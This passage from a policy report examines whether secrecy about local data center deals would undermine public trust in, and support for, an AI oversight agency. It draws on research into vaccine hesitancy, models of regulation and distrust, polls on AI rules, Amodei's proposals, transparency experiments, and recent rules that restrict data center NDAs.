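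Secrecy about a data center would most naturally lead residents to distrust the next data center proposal, and perhaps the next large project of any kind that officials bring them. Their distrust would extend to a body that tests AI models only if they saw building data centers and testing models as the same activity. They might, since the University of Virginia's experiment suggested that people who judge a data center are really judging the AI industry. Residents who see the data center as a bad zoning decision probably wouldn't distrust an AI safety agency because of it, but those who see it as part of "what AI companies do to us" could, much as Pakistani parents extended their distrust from hepatitis B vaccines to polio vaccines.

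According to *Confidence and Hesitancy During the Early Roll-out of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a review of early vaccination in the United States, Black Americans' hesitancy had more to do with doubts about the government's motives than with doubts about its competence. An AI agency would also find doubts about its motives harder to answer than doubts about its competence.

### How long it lasted and what helped

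Distrust from these events could last for decades. The Tuskegee pattern was still visible in 1998, 26 years after the news broke. Lowes and Montero studied sleeping sickness campaigns that had ended by 1956, and the children whose missed vaccinations they counted were born long afterward. The children's parents or grandparents must have passed something on, whether stories about the injections or a habit of avoiding clinics.

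In the Tuskegee case, by contrast, younger people do not seem to have inherited the distrust. Alsan and Wanamaker found no sign that living closer to the town made Black men who had been under 10 in 1972 more distrustful of doctors, which suggests that the effect was largely confined to those old enough to understand the news at the time. Hou and colleagues' vaccination results suggest that the effect lasted until 2021, but a regional difference could explain those results instead.

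People may pass on a direct experience, such as a forced injection in their own village, more reliably than a news story about strangers. If so, a secret data center deal should leave a more lasting impression on the town where it happened than on people who read about it. That town would be a very small part of the public whose support an AI agency needs.

Official apologies and promises have not clearly repaired the damage. President Bill Clinton apologized for the Tuskegee study in May 1997, but the pattern of distrust still appeared in the following year's survey. The apology may have weakened it, but there is no earlier survey to compare. In 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programs as cover, but Pakistani parents had no way to check whether the agency was keeping its word. Most of the studies in the review of vaccine hesitancy recommend that health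 officials acknowledge past abuses when they talk to Black communities, which is sensible advice, but a recommendation is not evidence that the approach works.

There is better evidence that good experiences with the people who provide care help. Black veterans, who had dealt with doctors in the military, were less affected by the Tuskegee news. The effect also seemed weaker in states with more Black doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an experiment in Oakland, California, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) randomly assigned Black men to see either a Black doctor or a doctor of another race. The men who saw a Black doctor agreed to more preventive tests and treatment, and better communication seemed to be an important reason. Lowes has told the American Economic Association that health campaigns in places with a history of abuse need "a lot of support from local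 leaders."

An AI oversight agency would find this hard to copy. Most people meet a doctor several times in their lives and can form their own opinion, but hardly anyone will deal with an inspector of AI models. The agency would have no group like the veterans, whose own good experience keeps bad news from eroding their trust. It would have to rely on people the public already trusts, such as independent scientists or local officials, to vouch for its work.

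### Trust in US health agencies since the pandemic

Public trust in an agency can change quickly without any secret coming to light. In polls by KFF, a health policy research organization, the share of Americans who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. Between those polls, a new administration took over the agency, replaced its outside vaccine advisers and began to change its recommendations.

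In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations because their governors no longer considered the CDC's reliable. Distrust of one health agency thus increased reliance on other health authorities, much as Nevadans turned to their governor over Yucca Mountain.

In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis and colleagues (2024) analyzed surveys of more than 440,000 American adults. The share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. People with more trust were more likely to have had COVID-19 and flu vaccines, but these surveys can't show that trust led them to get vaccinated, because political views affect both trust and vaccination.

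If an AI agency's reputation changes as fast as the CDC's did, whether people believe the agency could depend less on their memory of a local data center deal than on who is running the agency at the time. To detect an effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare people under the same administration, and preferably with the same party loyalties.

### Comparing bodily harm with land deals

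Secrecy about a data center should damage trust less than any of these medical cases. A resident may lose a view and some quiet, pay more for electricity, and feel that officials treated her with contempt. These harms are less serious than a doctor letting a patient die of a curable disease. The decision also affected the whole town, so she has less reason to feel singled out for harm.

The medical results can therefore serve as rough upper limits. In Pakistan, vaccination fell by 12% to 20% per standard deviation of Islamist support after a foreign power deceived people about medicine and an armed group campaigned on the deception. An NDA in one county is unlikely to reduce acceptance of AI rules by nearly that much, even among people who live there. The distrust in these cases mostly stayed within one field, so an effect that has to spread from land use to AI safety should be smaller still.

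These results may not be upper limits, because acting on distrust is riskier in medicine than in AI policy. People who avoid a doctor may get sick, and parents who refuse a vaccine put their own child at risk, so many people who distrusted medicine after these scandals must have gone to the clinic anyway. An ordinary voter who rejects an AI rule takes almost no personal risk. She can tell a pollster that she doesn't believe the agency, or vote for a candidate who wants to abolish it. A small amount of distrust might therefore be enough to change her answer, even though a much larger amount would not keep her from a doctor.

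The objection applies more to opinions than to behavior, and it is a reason not to use the medical figures as a forecast. But the voter must still connect the county's secret with the AI agency. The men who stopped seeing doctors after 1972 hardly had to make a connection, because the news was about doctors.

The health cases also differ from data centers in how many people they could reach. News of Tuskegee and of the CIA's ruse spread across whole countries, and each was a single, shocking story that people could easily remember. Data center NDAs are numerous and mostly dull. Distrust from many small disclosures could build over several years, or people could get used to the disclosures and stop paying attention. The medical studies each follow one large event, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

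## Whether distrust lowers or raises support for AI regulation

Secrecy about a data center could make some residents distrust officials, technology companies or both. They might then reject AI rules because they expect the regulator to be dishonest or to side with the companies. Or they might want more rules because they don't believe AI companies will behave well without them. If wanting more rules is the more common reaction, secrecy could make AI oversight easier to introduce, the opposite of the claimed effect.

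### The model of regulation and distrust

Governments tend to regulate business more heavily in countries where people trust one another less. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found the same pattern for trust in companies and in political institutions. This is puzzling because people who think their government is corrupt seem to have good reason to want less government.

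Aghion and colleagues explain it with a model in which people are either civic or uncivic, depending on how their families raised them. Anyone can start a business that earns its owner between 0 and 1. An uncivic owner also harms everyone else, for example through pollution, and the total harm is more than 1. People vote on whether new businesses should need an official's permission. The officials come from the same population, so a society with many uncivic owners also has many uncivic officials. Civic officials refuse every application because they fear the harm. Uncivic officials demand a bribe of 1/2, the amount that earns them the most. Civic owners won't pay it, so the only businesses that open belong to uncivic owners who expect to earn more than 1/2.

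Let *u* be the share of people who are uncivic and *e* the harm that each uncivic owner causes. Ignoring a tiny bonus that the model gives civic owners, society gains 1/2 − *ue* without regulation and *u*² × 1/2 × (3/4 − *e*) with it. The *u*² term appears because an uncivic owner has to meet an uncivic official. Only half of those owners can afford the bribe, and they earn 3/4 on average.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, if *e* is 2 and everyone is uncivic, society loses 1.5 without regulation but only 0.625 with it, even though every official takes bribes. If only 10% of people are uncivic, society gains 0.3 without regulation and loses slightly with it. For this value of *e*, people vote to regulate once more than about 27% of them are uncivic. If everyone is uncivic, they would like even stricter control, because closing every business would reduce the loss to zero.

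"Regulation and Distrust" draws much of its evidence from the World Values Survey, which interviewed people in dozens of countries between 1981 and 2003. Differences in trust account for about a third of the variation across 57 countries in how many steps it takes to open a business legally.

Comparing individuals within countries is more useful. People rated on a ten-point scale whether individuals should take more responsibility for providing for themselves or the government should take more responsibility for providing for them. Those with no confidence in major companies were 0.20 points closer to the government end than similar people who had at least a little. Those with no confidence in civil servants were only 0.03 points closer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If distrust caused by data center secrecy follows the same pattern, a resident who blames Google or Meta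 would want slightly more AI regulation, and one who blames the county would want about as much as before.

In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely to prefer one.

These associations are small and may not be causal. Aghion and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation, but not as proof. Losing a job, for example, may lead someone both to distrust companies and to want the government's help. The correlation across countries also disappears when only poor countries are compared, partly because some former communist countries had high distrust and little regulation. The survey question about whether the government should provide for people measures support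 for welfare at least as much as support for regulation.

The model also fits AI badly in one respect. Its corrupt officials do some good because the bribe keeps out owners who can't afford it, but the leading AI developers could afford nearly any bribe. If every uncivic owner in the example could easily pay, society would lose 1.5 with or without regulation. A voter who expects AI companies to capture their regulator would then have no reason to want regulation, however little she trusts the companies.

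### General support for AI regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no statistically significant association between support for regulating AI and trust in either government or technology firms. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". Support was higher among people who saw AI as risky and among those who knew more about it.

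The analysis found no overall link between distrust and support for regulation, but this could be because some distrustful people want more rules while others want fewer. Distrust of technology companies could also easily raise support by making AI seem riskier, and the analysis would miss this effect because it compared people who saw AI as equally risky. It is therefore better evidence against a strong effect of distrust in government than against a strong effect of distrust in companies.

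In an experiment within the survey, people chose between imaginary proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A proposal's purpose mattered most, and people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one meant to protect safety than one meant to promote innovation. Whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred the government, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

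On average, people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, including rules that technology firms would write for themselves. They seem to have supported regulation in general more than any particular version of it.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, but the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. In the summer, only 8% said it had done too much, and majorities of Democrats (80%), independents (61%) and Republicans (58%) said it had done too little.

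The surveys could still have missed a modest effect of the siting fights on that 68%. The summer survey of 1,320 people had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so if the spring survey was about as large, a change of up to five points between them could be due to chance. People may also have turned against data centers because of electricity prices, without losing trust in anyone.

Americans seem to want AI rules even from politicians they don't trust to write them. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report from Navigator, a project led by Democratic pollsters, found that 60% of 1,000 registered voters polled in December 2025 wanted more regulation. Yet 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know. The 2010 model is meant to explain a similar puzzle, although "don't know" is a weaker answer than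 distrust.

None of these questions named a rule, a regulator or a cost, so they measure demand for regulation but not acceptance of a particular law. To find out whether distrust lowers acceptance, researchers would have to describe a specific rule and vary who enforces it. For example, they could describe a rule that requires testing and vary whether the tester is a federal agency, a state university or a firm that the developer pays.

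### When people need to trust the government

In *Why Trust Matters* (2005), the political scientist Marc Hetherington offered a way to reconcile the two predictions. He argued that trust in government matters most when a policy asks people to make sacrifices, especially for someone else's benefit. A retiree can want her pension without trusting the government, because she sees the money arrive. But to support a program that taxes her to help strangers, she needs some trust that officials will spend the money well.

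Third Way, in a paper that cites Hetherington, similarly argues that mistrust reduces support for programs that require sacrifice. It adds future programs whose effects are hard to predict and existing ones whose effects people can see only indirectly. AI oversight has that problem even if it is free. When a safety test prevents a disaster, the public can't tell whether the disaster would have happened without the test.

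Sacrifice can also be ideological, as Rudolph and Evans (2005) argue in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*. A conservative who dislikes government spending makes such a sacrifice by supporting more of it, whether or not her own taxes rise. Rudolph and Evans found that trust in government raised support for spending more among conservatives than among liberals.

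Trust seems to help people accept policies they would otherwise resist. That probably explains the result above better than the possibility that people who trust the government simply want more government. *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* reports that trust also raised support for tax cuts, but only among liberals, for whom supporting tax cuts is an ideological sacrifice.

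This predicts that distrust will reduce support for AI oversight most among people who dislike regulation in principle. Lundgren and Tallberg found that political ideology made no difference to whether people thought AI requires regulation, but answering that question didn't require anyone to accept a new agency. A free-market conservative who fears AI might readily agree that it requires regulation, but need much more trust to support a federal body with the power to stop a company's product.

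Taxes are a harder test because a tax increase demands more of people than a tax cut does (Steinmo, Tuxhorn and D'Attoma 2019). Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin (2019) used a 2016 survey of 23 European countries to study support for higher taxes on fossil fuels. Many people who believed in climate change still opposed the taxes, but the link between belief and support was stronger where political trust was higher. People who distrust politicians may doubt that the tax will reduce emissions, or suspect that the government only wants the money.

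Fear of AI could affect support for regulation the way belief in climate change affects support for climate policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier are more likely to want it regulated. Trust made no difference to their answers, but the question didn't mention cost. If the European pattern holds, people who fear AI but distrust government would stop supporting a rule once it had a visible cost. Politicians then couldn't count on support from all of the 68% who said in the Annenberg survey that the government had done too little.

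Toward the end of Germany's first COVID-19 lockdown, in April and May 2020, the economist Katrin Schmelz (2021) asked 4,799 residents of Germany how far they would agree to measures such as vaccination, masks and a contact-tracing app, both if the measures were voluntary and if the government enforced them. A substantial share were less willing under enforcement. This reaction was common for vaccination and the tracing app but rare for masks, and it was less common among people who trusted the government and the information it provided.

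Neither study assigned trust at random, so people who distrust the government may differ in other ways that explain their answers. The German respondents were also describing what they would do, at a time when no vaccine existed. But both results fit Hetherington's argument in quite different settings, which suggests that distrust would reduce support for an AI rule that raised people's bills or controlled their behavior, such as identity checks for users, much more than for a rule that bound only a few companies.

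### Who would bear the costs of AI oversight

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a law that would be binding on companies. It has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, a limit on how fast companies use AI to build better AI, and a slower pace across the industry. The testing proposal includes a power to block models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quote the main provisions.

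The table takes the more specific ones. The last column is an inference from how each would work.

| Form of oversight | Who would pay | Who must comply | What the public must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally | Developers | Developers | That the company left out nothing important |
| Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Developers or taxpayers | Developers | The verdict, because testers can't safely publish everything about biological or hacking risks |
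| Evaluators inside companies, with roughly the access of employees | Developers, and whoever employs the evaluators | Developers | That the evaluators are independent and would speak up |
| Power to block a model's release, training or internal use | Developers, and customers who don't get the model | Developers | That officials judged the danger correctly and favored no one |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Developers, and people who would benefit from faster progress | Developers | That companies keep to the wait inside their own labs |

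Ordinary people would not have to obey any of these rules, so Schmelz's finding about enforcement and Tyler's finding that people obey authorities they see as legitimate hardly apply. The direct costs to the public look small in most rows. If Hetherington is right, distrust left over from a data center fight should do little to reduce support for risk assessments or evaluators, at least until someone asks taxpayers to fund them.

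Most of the rules require the public to believe findings it can't check. Companies would write their own risk assessments, a weakness Amodei has conceded. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's September essay, which says of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A resident of Boyce, where officials cited an outside study but wouldn't release it, would recognize the problem. But distrust of the company also gives her a reason to want independent testers, so here it supports more oversight.

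Distrust of companies is also a reason to make the rules compulsory. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

OpenAI's agreements with its first outside evaluators show why voluntary promises may not satisfy a skeptic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but judges that the arrangement falls short of the pledge.

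Distrust of government could do the most damage to the power to block a model. Customers would notice if a product disappeared, and the reasons might be secret. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is still immature. If he is right, the public would have to rely on the judgment and honesty of officials who couldn't fully explain their decisions. People whose county used an NDA to keep a data center secret have some reason to doubt that those officials deserve their trust.

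The downside of the waiting period depends on its length. Using a model with generous assumptions, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Few voters would notice such a delay, though the forecast is very uncertain. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks would affect the public even less, since Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The decision may hurt the company, however. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

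Lifland wants much more than this. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The public would then give up benefits, including medical advances, the one it most expects. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to do good (57%) than harm (16%). Parents of a sick child might reasonably ask why they should wait several years for a cure because officials say a model is dangerous. So the stricter AI oversight becomes, the more it will probably depend on trust in government.

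Legal liability depends less on public trust in a regulator, because courts hear much of the evidence in the open. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed every safety law. A voter who expects a regulator to side with the companies could still support such liability. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, so liability is a poor substitute for testing when the danger is a catastrophe. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think liability alone isn't enough.

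Distrust of companies could also turn people against regulation if the companies propose it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that advocating regulation had led people to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that suit itself. A resident who saw a developer write her county's NDA may suspect that AI companies are writing their own safety law. In that case, distrust of companies would lower support for a particular law, though it raises support for regulation in general. Whether this happens probably depends on who else backs the law.

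### A data center with safety rules attached

In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, AI safety guardrails cut opposition to a local data center from 57% to 38%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it had an interest in the result, although it describes its work as independent research.

A 19-point fall is large, especially since rules about AI models do nothing about a data center's noise or water use. Many people who oppose data centers may be worried about AI itself, or any attractive condition might have produced a fall. The word "guardrails" is reassuring, and the voters heard about a benefit without any drawbacks. A fairer test would have offered some of them a different benefit, such as a cap on household electricity bills, and compared the results.

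The institute's summary also overstates the result. According to the summary, 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center built alongside guardrails. But only 47% of all voters said they would allow one when the alternative was keeping it out. The higher figures appear to come from another question, in which voters chose between a data center with guardrails and one without any rules. On that question 74% chose guardrails, but someone who opposes both would naturally pick the regulated one.

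The guardrails might also have won over fewer voters if the survey had named the agency that would enforce them or mentioned that county officials had already signed an NDA with the developer. A follow-up survey could include either fact for a random half of respondents.

A local official would have trouble acting on the poll, because a county can limit noise but can't test an AI model. A council that promised AI safety rules when it approved a data center would depend on Congress or the state to supply them. If residents later learned that no such rules existed, they would have a better reason for distrust than most NDAs give them.

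### Whether the backlash helps safety policy

The strongest argument that the backlash helps AI regulation is that it has made politicians pay attention. In December 2025, most voters told Russell and colleagues that they had heard little or nothing about new data centers. Less than a year later, voters approved nearly every local limit on the ballot, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that midterm voters had sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI". The Senate Democratic leader's office has promised to make AI a top priority. AI safety has long been a technical subject with few organized voters behind it, so even a vague public demand could help a bill pass.

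A federal bill may still fail. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, while Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. If Congress does nothing, the backlash could matter more in the states, which have led on AI regulation so far. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, according to Lotz.

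The argument that the backlash distorts policy starts from the public's greatest concern about data centers, which in Russell and colleagues' poll was that they would use too much energy and raise utility bills. Voters preferred an argument for protecting consumers and the environment to one for encouraging more construction by 44 points, but preferred an argument for slowing or stopping construction by only 4. A legislator could therefore satisfy many of these voters with a law on electricity rates that doesn't regulate AI models. Such a law would address their complaint well, but it would also relieve some of the political pressure that AI safety advocates hope to benefit from.

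Moratoriums are a blunt way to make AI safer. They might slow AI development by limiting computing power, which some safety advocates would welcome. But they also block data centers that would store hospital records or stream films, and a developer can often build in another state. They don't require anyone to test a model or report an accident. Masley worries that voters will treat a moratorium as the tough position on AI and then lose interest in the models. That is plausible. Annenberg's steady 68% shows no sign of it, but the survey ended in July, before most of the year's ballot campaigns.

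Distrust could also produce AI laws that are strict but badly designed. After people lost faith in the Department of Energy, Congress wrote detailed requirements for nuclear waste into law to limit the department's discretion. AI models change much faster than the geology of a waste site, so a law that named specific tests could be out of date within a year, and testers would still have to run them. Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency make the waiting period substantially longer when it saw a need. Distrustful legislators might refuse to give an agency that freedom, or insist that it publish everything, including details that would help someone build a weapon.

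On this evidence, the backlash probably makes some AI law more likely to pass. Secrecy about data centers may do more harm by making people unwilling to give a regulator any discretion than by turning them against AI regulation. That would weaken the parts of oversight that depend on confidential evidence and official judgment, such as blocking a model that has not yet hurt anyone. No one has yet surveyed residents of a town with an NDA about how much discretion they would allow.

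## Whether disclosure restores trust

In 2025 and 2026 a few governments restricted NDAs for data centers, and Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised to stop using them with local officials. If this openness restores trust, the harm from secrecy may be temporary and may barely affect public trust in an AI agency set up several years from now. In research on government transparency, openness raises trust slightly on average, and the effect depends on what officials disclose and when.

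### Four kinds of openness

People use the word "transparency" for at least four practices. Officials can publish the facts, such as how much water a data center will use. They can publish their reasons for deciding that the tax revenue was worth the water. They can let residents watch the negotiations or read the drafts. And they can disclose the project early enough for residents to change the result.

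A town can release figures, open its decision to the public, or announce a project early without doing the other two. The Dalles released Google's water figures 13 months after its council had approved the water deal, so residents got the facts too late to use them. A council that settles the terms in private and then debates the project in public has opened very little of the process. If officials announce a project early but release no figures, residents have time to discuss it but little information to go on.

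An NDA ban doesn't guarantee any of the four, because it frees officials to talk without requiring them to say anything.

### Explaining a decision or letting people watch

Officials may be able to negotiate in private and still make a decision seem legitimate. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011), participants read short fictional accounts of decisions made by representatives in a school. The accounts varied in how much the public could see. People were more willing to accept the process if they learned the reasons for the decision. Representatives who met behind closed doors could get much of this benefit by justifying the decision carefully afterward. Full openness did better only when people saw the representatives arguing respectfully and rationally.

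The 2014 version of *When does transparency generate legitimacy?* calls transparency reforms "rather unpredictable phenomena". A county could easily lose support by livestreaming a bad-tempered meeting.

These experiments suggest that a council could keep its talks with a developer private and still earn some acceptance with a good written explanation. But a school decision has lower stakes than a decision about a data center, and residents must also believe the explanation. In Boyce, Louisiana, officials cited the outside study as a reason for confidence, and people booed because they couldn't read it.

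Openness may also work less well for the decisions an AI agency would make. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that openness is less effective when a policy involves trade-offs about human life, death or well-being. For example, an agency might let a company release a model that could speed up medical research but carries a small risk of helping someone make a weapon. If the agency honestly explained how it had weighed the benefit against the risk, some people would object to its making such a trade-off.

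*Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a German experiment, is closer to a secret data center deal because it varied when the public could see the terms. In July 2017, 2,575 people read about an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia, on either trade or the environment. One group read that negotiators had put every proposal online immediately. Another read that the public had no access until the talks ended, when the results went online. A third read nothing about the process. Everyone then rated the same agreement from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good).

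For both the environmental and the trade agreement, people who read that the talks were secret were about 20 percentage points less likely to rate the agreement positively than people who read that they were open. Compared with hearing nothing about the process, reading about secrecy lowered positive ratings by 20 points for the environmental agreement and 9 for the trade agreement. Reading about openness raised them by 11 points for the trade agreement but made no difference for the environmental one. Germans had recently protested against two real trade agreements, so many of them may have assumed that trade talks are secret unless told otherwise. If Americans now assume the same about data centers, being open from the start could gain a town more support for a data center than for a popular project.

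The effect looks smaller on the rating scale itself. Secrecy lowered the average rating by about 0.4 points out of a possible 5, or 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale that Esaiasson and colleagues used in Sweden. That is small, though larger than the average effect of procedure on acceptance in their experiments (0.04). Secrecy lowered ratings by a similar amount among people who thought they personally gained from globalization and people who didn't, so it seems to put off even those who expect to benefit.

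The people who read about secret talks knew that the results had gone online afterward, so publishing them late did not remove the penalty. No group in the experiment read about secret talks followed by a careful explanation, which de Fine Licht's work suggests might have helped. The experiment also measured what people thought of the agreement, not whether they trusted the negotiators.

### The average effect on trust

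Wang and Guan, in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), pooled 436 estimates from 49 studies of how transparency affects trust in government. The average effect was positive and statistically significant but small, at 0.13. If that figure is a correlation, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust (0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017). If it is a difference in standard deviations, transparency would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 55th.

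Transparency increased trust less when people got the information through a computer and when it concerned how officials make decisions. Both conditions are common in data center disputes. Posting a contract on the parish website, as West Feliciana Parish did, therefore probably won't change many people's opinion of the parish, though it is worth doing for other reasons. Wang and Guan also found that the effect did not rise steadily with the amount of openness, and that it varied with what they call the "color" of transparency, presumably whether the information makes the government look good or bad.

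Even 0.13 may be too high. Ripamonti, in a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, found that surveys often link transparency with trust, but many ask the same people to rate both. Someone who likes her mayor will tend to call him open as well as trustworthy. The survey of wind farm neighbors has the same weakness. Experiments avoid it, and Ripamonti found their results more ambiguous. He also points out that most researchers have studied how people react to the information rather than to the government's choice to disclose it. For a county trying to regain trust after a secret deal, that choice may matter more than the contents of the documents.

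A broader review by Cucciniello and colleagues (2017), covering 187 works published between 1990 and 2015, concluded that transparency is better at increasing participation and reducing corruption than at producing trust or legitimacy. A disclosure rule could therefore get residents better terms on water and tax breaks even if they still distrust the council that negotiated the deal.

### Openness that costs support

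Honest disclosure can make people trust an authority more and its plans less. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) report experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read either vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine or specific messages disclosing its good or bad features. Those who read about the bad features were less willing to accept the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more.

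Vague communication about vaccine side effects did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that openness is still the better policy, even though it causes hesitancy. He calls this hesitancy "reason-based", which means health authorities can still talk to people about it, and says that trust will be needed in the next health crisis.

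If the same trade-off applies to data centers, disclosure would hurt some people and benefit others. Suppose a county discloses that a project would use a fifth of the local water supply. Support for the project falls, which hurts the developer and any officials who wanted the tax revenue. Trust in the county rises, which partly benefits whoever needs the public's trust later, including an AI agency. Officials who are judged on whether the data center gets built therefore have little reason to disclose. Voters and researchers who judge a disclosure policy by whether opposition falls may also call it a failure even where it is increasing trust in the county.

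However, the vaccine experiments compared honest messages with vague ones, whereas officials in Beaver Dam and Rosemount released no message at all. A vague press release may gain a developer nothing, but silence until the contracts are signed can still keep opponents from stopping a project. The experiments also tested authorities who volunteered bad news, and a county may get less credit if it releases a figure because a newspaper is about to win it in court.

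In a smaller British experiment, reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 adults read a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, in a version that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their willingness to be vaccinated fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation (0.34, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.56).

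Admitting uncertainty at the start seems to do little harm to trust. In another British trial, in April 2021, researchers rewrote a persuasive message about vaccines to give the risks, the benefits and the quality of the evidence. People who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found the balanced version slightly more trustworthy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and a test with messages about nuclear power had a similar result. An AI agency therefore takes a risk when it declares a model "safe". An agency that had said beforehand what its tests could miss would probably lose less trust if the model later caused harm.

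### What the new rules cover

The reforms so far differ in whom they bind, and most of them restrict NDAs without requiring anyone to publish anything.

| Measure | Who has to follow it | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima County, Arizona, policy | County officials | Disclosure at least 90 days before a county vote | Adopted September 2025, widened September 2026 |
| Delaware Senate Bill 312 | State agencies, counties and municipalities | No NDAs that hide information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more | Passed both houses in June 2026; unclear whether the governor signed it |
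| Pennsylvania executive order | State agencies under the governor | No NDAs with data center developers | Signed August 18, 2026 |
| North Dakota Senate Bill 2406 | State and local agencies, and anyone acting for them | No NDAs on data centers or industrial projects, with an exception for legally confidential information | Went to a special session in September 2026; outcome unclear |
| Microsoft pledge | Microsoft | No NDAs with local governments | Announced March 2026 |
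| Amazon pledge | Amazon | No NDAs with public officials | Announced October 2026 |
| OpenAI pledge | OpenAI | No NDAs with public officials, with narrow protection for business information | Announced November 2026 |

Pima County's policy is the only one in the table that sets a deadline for telling the public. According to Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County votes to change two policies about NDAs* (2025), officials must disclose a project's details at least 90 days before any county body votes on it. If the rule had applied to Project Blue, residents would have known the details by mid-March 2025, three months before the supervisors voted to sell the land. A new NDA initially lasts 180 days, and the county can extend it up to the two-year limit. The supervisors also get a confidential list of NDAs every quarter, so none of them should again be bound by one without knowing it.

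The vote was 4–1. Steve Christy, who voted against the policy, called it a "farce" and feared it would lead companies to think the county was not open for business. The regional chamber of commerce did not oppose it.

A county rule can't govern decisions that other bodies make. A week before the vote, Project Blue's developer and the local utility had asked state regulators to approve a power supply of 286 megawatts by 2028, and the county's 90-day rule didn't apply to that request. The rule also wouldn't help residents if existing zoning allowed a data center without a vote. The city of Tucson later adopted its own policy, which allows an NDA to last three years, Arizona Luminaria reports.

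The county policy also did not apply to existing NDAs at first. In the summer of 2026 the supervisors told their staff to ask companies with older NDAs to follow the new rules, though Supervisor Jennifer Allen acknowledged that doing so was "clearly optional," according to Arizona Luminaria. That September the supervisors passed a revision, again by 4–1, with a sample letter asking those companies to comply within 30 days to keep their NDAs active. The revision also extended the policy from economic development to other land projects, and widened a separate review to cover any project that expects to use about 7.5 million gallons of water a month or needs a large new substation, Arizona Luminaria reports.

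Delaware's bill would bind every level of government in the state. It covers data centers that can use 100 megawatts or more, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026). WBOC reports that the bill as introduced would have voided any NDA that broke the rule. The Senate passed the bill 20–0 and the House 37–3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). On August 26 the governor signed a package of bills on data centers and energy costs, but the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026) describes that package as addressing who pays for power.

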